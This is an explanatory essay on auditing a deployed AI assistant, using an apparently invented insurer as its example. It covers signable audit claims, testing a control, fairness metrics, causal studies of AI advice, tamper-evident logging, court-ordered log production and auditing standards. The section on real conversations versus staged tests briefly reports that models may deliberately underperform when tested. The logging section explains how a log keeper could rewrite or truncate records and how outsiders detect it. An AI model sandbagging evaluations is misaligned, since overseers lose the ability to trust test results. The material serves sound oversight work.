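The next table has a sentence the auditor could sign for each conclusion, if she had the evidence, and one that claims too much.

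| Conclusion | She could sign | Claims too much |
|---|---|---|
| A failure happened | "On July 14, the assistant told a customer who reported chest pain to wait for a decision on his claim." | "The assistant tells customers with chest pain to wait." |
| Rate | "We found 90 critical failures in July. If we recognised every failure we read, there were at most 1,080, with 95% confidence." | "There were 90 critical failures in July." |
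| A control exists | "On December 1, the live assistant had a check for medical emergencies." | "The insurer protects customers in emergencies." |
| The control works | "The check flagged 90 of 100 critical conversations that we had found by other means." | "The check catches dangerous advice." |
| Harm | "The family says that the customer waited until morning after reading the advice. We do not know whether earlier treatment would have helped." | "The assistant damaged the customer's health." |
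| No such failure | "The assistant cannot cancel a policy, because its account lacks the permission. We tested this on December 1." | "The assistant never makes unauthorised changes." |
| Comparison | "On the same 1,000 emergency questions, the old version gave dangerous advice 60 times and the new one 30 times." | "The new version is safer." |

The statements she could sign give a date, a number or a method, so readers can tell what would prove them wrong. Brundage and colleagues give a similar example for the least thorough audits on their scale, in which the auditors report that a three-week evaluation through the API found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

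A single counterexample can refute a claim about every case, so such claims are much easier to refute than to support. In an invented example from Zhao, a firm says that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The auditor narrows this claim to emails with attachments in March. For one of them, the agent's log contains a confirmation in the chat window, but the server that issues approvals has no record of an approval. If the server's log is complete, this email refutes the claim. The firm has lost the server's log for the hour when another email was sent, so the verdict on that email is "undecidable". To support the claim, the auditor would need an approval for every email and an independent record showing that none is missing.

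An auditor needs separate evidence that a control works, because its configuration shows only what the system could do. She also has to choose test cases without relying on the control's own flags. If she tests the emergency check on 100 critical conversations it has already flagged, it will flag them all again, and she will report a perfect result for a check that missed 10 of July's critical failures.

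To compare two versions in live use, the insurer could randomly send half of a month's customers to each. If the old version fails critically once in 10,000 conversations and the new one half as often, they will produce about 50 and 25 critical failures in roughly 500,000 conversations each. A gap that large rarely arises by chance, but the auditor would have to find nearly all of the failures to see it. In a random sample of 30,000 conversations from each half, she would expect three critical failures from the old version and one or two from the new, which is almost no evidence that either version is safer.

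### The COMPAS dispute

In their 2016 dispute, ProPublica and Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, measured fairness differently. ProPublica used the false positive rate, the share of people marked as high-risk among those who did not reoffend. Northpointe used the false discovery rate, the share of people who did not reoffend among those marked as high-risk. Both rates are based on the same errors, divided by different totals. Vadlamani and colleagues describe a later check with an auditing program that confirmed both sides' claims.

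Invented numbers show how far apart the results can be.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffended | 500 | 250 |
| Marked as high-risk | 400 | 200 |
| Marked as high-risk but did not reoffend | 100 | 50 |
| False positive rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 50 / 750 ≈ 6.7% |
| False discovery rate | 100 / 400 = 25% | 50 / 200 = 25% |

This tool treats the groups alike by Northpointe's measure, but ProPublica's measure shows that it wrongly marks people in group A three times as often. Better data would not settle the matter, so someone has to decide which error matters more. If one group reoffends more, and the tool finds the same share of reoffenders in both groups with equally reliable warnings, its false positive rates must differ unless it never raises a false alarm.

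An audit's result can likewise depend on how "critical" is defined. Suppose the insurer has promised no more than ten critical failures a month. In July, its staff confirmed 73 conversations in which the advice could have caused serious harm, and they know of two customers who were injured. The insurer broke its promise if "critical" covers possible serious harm, but kept it if the word covers only known injuries. Anyone who chooses the definition after seeing these numbers can therefore choose the audit's result.

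Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, the scientific practice in which researchers record their questions, metrics and success criteria before they know any results. The insurer's auditor could deposit her severity rule and threshold with a third party before she opens the logs. If she then discovers an unforeseen danger, she should report it, but separately from the results under the original rule.

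### From a conversation to a harm

The log shows what the assistant told the man with chest pain, but nobody can observe what he would have done without its advice. He might have called an ambulance or gone to bed.

The auditor can rerun the conversation, but that won't show how a different reply would have changed the man's evening. She has to compare groups of customers to study the effect on people.

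*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes such a comparison with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies. The researchers analysed the transcripts and questioned the participants again two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Even for the most severe problems, the share was 62%. The group with problems felt slightly worse than the control group straight after the conversation, but this difference had disappeared by the follow-up.

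The trial makes it plausible that many of the insurer's customers act on its assistant's advice. It does not show how many would have acted differently without a chatbot, because the control group also used one. The researchers filtered out potentially harmful replies before participants saw them, so the trial cannot measure the effects of dangerous advice. Participants who followed the advice reported a greater improvement in well-being, but they had chosen to follow it. Luettgau and colleagues point out that people who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better.

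Random assignment to a chatbot does not isolate the effect of what the chatbot writes. In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) imagine a therapist and an internet troll who are both assigned a chatbot told to be uncivil. The therapist calms the conversation down, while the troll replies with an insult and escalates it, so the amount of incivility they encounter depends partly on who they are. If customers given the insurer's new version see a doctor sooner, the auditor can attribute this to the version as a whole, but not yet to its sentence about ambulances.

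*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) proposes a way to study features of replies with ordinary logs. Because a language model chooses its words partly by chance, every reply is a small experiment. The provider would also log at least one other reply the model could have given, and its probability relative to the one the user saw. If the model's developer does not reveal probabilities, analysts can estimate them by generating several extra replies.

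The insurer's assistant advised waiting in 30 of 50 reruns, so chance partly decided which customers received that advice. Customers who received it can therefore be compared with those who did not, as in a randomised trial that would be unethical to run. This comparison measures the effect of the replies as the model writes them, including other features they tend to share, such as a reassuring tone. But ten affected customers are far too few, and the insurer has to phone them as soon as it finds them, which changes the outcome it wants to measure. The method is better suited to common problems, such as confusing explanations of the excess.

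An insurer can also learn from changes that it introduces in stages. Suppose it adds clearer wording about emergency cover in half of its regions in September and in the others in October. Claims data show how many customers who asked about chest pain went to an emergency department within a day. From August to September, the share rises from 40% to 52% in the regions with the new wording and from 41% to 44% in the rest. The estimated effect is

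(52 − 40) − (44 − 41) = 9 percentage points

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed everywhere, such as the weather. But with 300 customers per month in each half, the margin of error is about 11 points, so chance could explain the result. The insurer should never delay repairing a dangerous fault to get such a comparison.

Researchers can also test the effect of AI assistants by removing access to them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a small effect. Two weeks after the experiment the difference was 0.16, but this figure is less certain because 76% of the two-week group answered the survey, compared with only 66% of the one-day group.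 The experiment measured the effect of having AI assistants available, mostly for people who use them to get things done, so an auditor could not use it to attribute a user's loneliness to a particular conversation.

Following users without random assignment gives weaker evidence. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service with chatbot characters, but obtained chat histories from only 237. It used a statistical correction because people who donate their chats may differ from those who do not. An insurer that asked customers for permission to link their chats to medical records would face the same problem. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the same service twice, about a year apart, and linked sustained companionship with chatbots to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. But unhappy people may seek out chatbots,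 and the study measured contact with people only in the second survey, so it cannot show which came first.

### Whether the logs are genuine and complete

All these methods assume that nobody has changed the logs and that they include every conversation. An auditor has to check these two assumptions separately. Zhao notes in the work on auditable claims that no field in a log reveals an event that nobody recorded.

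A provider can protect its log entries with a hash chain. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and in practice any change to the text produces a different code. Each entry contains the hash of the one before it. If someone edits the chest-pain conversation, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next entry.

*BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI-assisted genetic design, explains that someone who controls both the log and the checking program could still rewrite the log from any point and recalculate all the later hashes. They could also cut off the end undetected, because a shortened chain is still valid. To detect either change, an outsider has to hold a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries. The insurer could send both to its auditor every midnight. If it then altered July's log after the daughter's complaint in August, the hashes would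 no longer match the auditor's copies.

A cloud company's own checks may not be enough when the company is a party to a dispute. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that AWS CloudTrail, Amazon's logging service, requires users to trust Amazon as the operator.

With a Merkle tree, the auditor doesn't have to recalculate a long chain. The software combines the entries' hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash remains. To prove that a log of a million conversations contains a particular one, the insurer supplies only about 20 hashes. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design that needed 3 KB of proof for a log of 80 million events. Certificate Transparency, which protects the certificates of secure websites, uses the same technique.

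None of this helps if the insurer never logged a conversation or logged a false text from the start. The auditor then needs a record that the insurer does not write, such as the request count that the model developer keeps for billing. The developer may also have the texts, though not for long. In 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, according to Ezell and colleagues, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt out of storage.

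Random sampling is useful if the auditor draws the sample herself after the insurer has sent her the hash. If she picks 300 session numbers at random from an outside web host's list and requests their logs, she has a 95% chance of noticing when 1% of the month's logs are missing. Her chance falls to about 2% if someone has removed only the logs of the 73 confirmed critical failures. She would find those missing logs by comparing the host's complete list with the insurer's.

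A provider can also mislead with genuine logs by choosing which ones to show. Selection became an issue when news organisations and authors sued OpenAI over copyright. The US magistrate judge Wang (2025) ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*). The plaintiffs later agreed to a sample of 20 million conversations without identifying details. In October 2025, OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations involving the plaintiffs' works, saying this would better protect users' privacy. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample because even seemingly irrelevant conversations were necessary for a complete analysis, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

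Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that a district judge upheld the order on January 5, 2026. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he found that Wang had adequately weighed privacy, given the sample's limited size, the removal of identifying details and an existing protective order.

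An auditor has the same reason to refuse a filtered sample. If the insurer gave her only the conversations that contain "chest pain", she could not calculate a rate or find customers who used other words. The period the logs cover also matters. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected texts. Later logs would presumably contain fewer copied passages. O'Brien and Noveck (2026) report in *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* that the news organisations asked the court in July to penalise OpenAI for allegedly hiding evidence.

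### When the provider refuses access

IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026) requires a financial auditor whose access to evidence is restricted by management to ask management to lift the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor informs the people who oversee management and looks for other ways to obtain the evidence. If she finds none, her opinion depends on how much of the accounts the missing evidence could affect.

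| | Could matter, but only for a limited part | Could matter for the accounts as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| She has enough evidence and finds errors | Qualified opinion: the accounts are sound "except for" these errors | Adverse opinion |
| She cannot get enough evidence | Qualified opinion: sound "except for the possible effects" of the gap | Withdrawal from the audit or, if that is not possible, a disclaimer, which states that she gives no opinion |

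If the insurer withheld the logs of one small branch, its auditor could still sign a conclusion about the rest. But if it withheld all night-time logs, the auditor would probably have to disclaim any conclusion on emergency advice, because the worst failures may occur when no staff are available. IAASA also does not let an auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole approve part of them in the same report, which prevents a company from advertising a partial approval.

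Brundage and colleagues want auditors to go further and assume that hidden evidence is unfavourable when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They call this an "adverse inference" and cite the international version of the same standard as precedent. The Irish text does not support this very well, because it allows auditors to give an adverse opinion only when they have enough evidence and requires them to withdraw or issue a disclaimer when they don't.

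There is a good argument for the tougher rule, which gives a negative result to a company that withholds its logs. Without it, a company with terrible logs would rather withhold them and receive a disclaimer. But under that rule the auditor would report a suspicion as a finding. She can keep much of the deterrent by putting the refusal at the top of her report: "The insurer refused to show us its night-time logs and gave no reason. We therefore reach no conclusion on its emergency advice." Customers and regulators can then draw their own negative conclusions from the refusal.

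### Real conversations and staged tests

Logs of real conversations show how the assistant performs under ordinary conditions, where customers leave out symptoms or change the subject and the claims tool times out. Brundage and colleagues warned in 2026 that models may deliberately underperform in tests. Real conversations reduce this problem because they give a model less reason to suspect that it is being tested.

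Companies can exploit tests too. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran more cleanly in the laboratory than on the road. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test questions without her consent. She can also add "canary" data, such as a unique string of characters, to her questions. If a later model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on her questions. She also has to confirm that the system she tests is the one customers use.

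The main advantage of staged tests is that they reach situations too rare for the logs. Suppose that in five conversations a month, a parent describes a baby who is hard to wake. The auditor writes 200 versions of such a message, and the assistant gives dangerous advice in 20 of them. Combining the two sources gives

expected failures = 5 × 20/200 = 0.5 a month

That is six a year, but any one month's logs have about a 59% chance of containing none. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely her 200 messages resemble what frightened parents write, so it would help to base them on the real conversations she has.
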